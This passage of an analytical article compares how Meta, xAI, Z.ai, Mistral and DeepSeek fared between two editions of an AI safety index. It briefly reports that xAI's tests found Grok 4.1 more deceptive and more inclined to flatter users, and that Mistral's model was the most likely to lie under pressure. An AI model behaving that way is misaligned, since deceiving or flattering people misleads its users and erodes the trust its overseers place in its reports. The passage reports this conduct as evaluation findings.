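Meta was also the only company whose Risk Assessment grade rose between the two editions, so the grade probably rose because of its long report on Muse Spark rather than a more generous panel. Meta's framework grade rose because it added detail on how it identifies risks and models threats, even though it weakened its promise to pause development.

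Meta's grade in Current Harms fell, and it had a bad entry under the new indicator on safety incidents. Court filings unsealed in January 2026 alleged that Mark Zuckerberg personally approved letting minors use AI companions for romantic and sexual conversations, despite warnings from Meta's staff. Meta said New Mexico's attorney general had chosen documents selectively, but it later lost the case.

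Between the two editions, Meta replaced its open-weight Llama 4 with Muse Spark, whose weights it keeps private. This removed one possible objection to its safeguards, but its grade in the domain still fell. Closing their weights would therefore not guarantee Z.ai or DeepSeek a better grade. The institute may not have fully counted the change, for or against Meta, because one entry records that the new model's weights are private while another still credits Meta with letting users run its best model themselves.

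xAI's losses were concentrated in Governance and Information Sharing, where it lost about a full point each. It stopped answering the survey. Reviewers found it largely silent on policy apart from Elon Musk's personal support for SB 1047, an earlier California safety bill, and they saw a gap between his statements and the company's conduct. In Governance, the main new fact was that SpaceX had bought xAI. The panel may also have judged missing whistleblowing policies more harshly than before, as it seems to have done with the Chinese companies.

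xAI's framework did not protect it from any of this. The company was among the five that had published or updated fuller frameworks, according to the institute, but its grade for Safety Frameworks fell from a D+ to a D. In Risk Assessment, reviewers criticised the lack of any data on automated AI research. They were also concerned about the model's behaviour, and xAI's own tests had found Grok 4.1 more deceptive and more inclined to flatter users.

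### How Meta overtook Z.ai

Z.ai led Meta by 0.02 points in December and trailed it by 0.44 in July. Meta gained 0.22 over that period and Z.ai lost 0.24, so each company contributed about half of the change.

Meta had a framework in both editions and Z.ai had none in either, so simply having one can't explain the reversal. Meta's improved framework grade explains a small part of it. With letter grades converted to points, Meta gained 1.6 points on Z.ai in Risk Assessment, 1.3 each in Governance and Information Sharing, and 0.4 in Safety Frameworks. It lost 1.3 points to Z.ai in Current Harms.

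In December, Z.ai also made up for the missing document with higher grades in other areas. The Future of Life Institute gave Meta a D+ and Z.ai a D- in Safety Frameworks, a difference of 0.6 points. Z.ai more than made up that difference in Information Sharing, where it got a C- and Meta got a D-, and it was also one grade step ahead in Risk Assessment. It fell behind Meta when it lost those advantages.

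Changes in the panel may partly explain both Z.ai's decline and Meta's rise. But Meta also gave the reviewers new material in the domains where it improved. Z.ai answered the same survey in July but supplied no comparable test report and no whistleblowing policy, though it could have supplied both without a formal framework.

### Mistral's last place

Mistral had no framework either, and it scored 0.33, below all three Chinese companies. It trailed Z.ai by 0.55 points, a larger gap than the one between Z.ai and Meta. So some other factor made more difference among the companies without a framework than having one would have.

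Most of the gap came from the Current Harms domain, which accounted for 1.7 of the 2.7 points by which Z.ai led Mistral when letter grades are converted to points. Another 0.7 came from Safety Frameworks. Neither company had a framework, but reviewers gave Z.ai partial credit for its safety team. The remaining 0.3 came from Information Sharing.

Mistral's complaint that the index does not suit its approach has some merit. A company that sells open models to businesses may expect its customers to add their own filters, and its models will then score poorly on benchmarks that reward refusals. But Mistral's model also did worst of the eight tested on two measures that do not focus on refusing harmful requests. It was the most likely to lie under pressure, and its confidence matched its accuracy least well.

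Max Tegmark told AFP, in the report carried by NDTV, that the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey without getting an answer. Reviewers considered the company more dismissive of severe risks than any of the others.

Mistral is a useful comparison for DeepSeek in particular, because both companies release the weights of their best models, neither has a framework or a published whistleblowing policy, and neither responded to the survey. Outside Current Harms, DeepSeek averaged between 0.36 and 0.42 and Mistral between 0.26 and 0.40. If the panel had marked DeepSeek down for being Chinese, a French company with an equally thin record would probably have scored higher.
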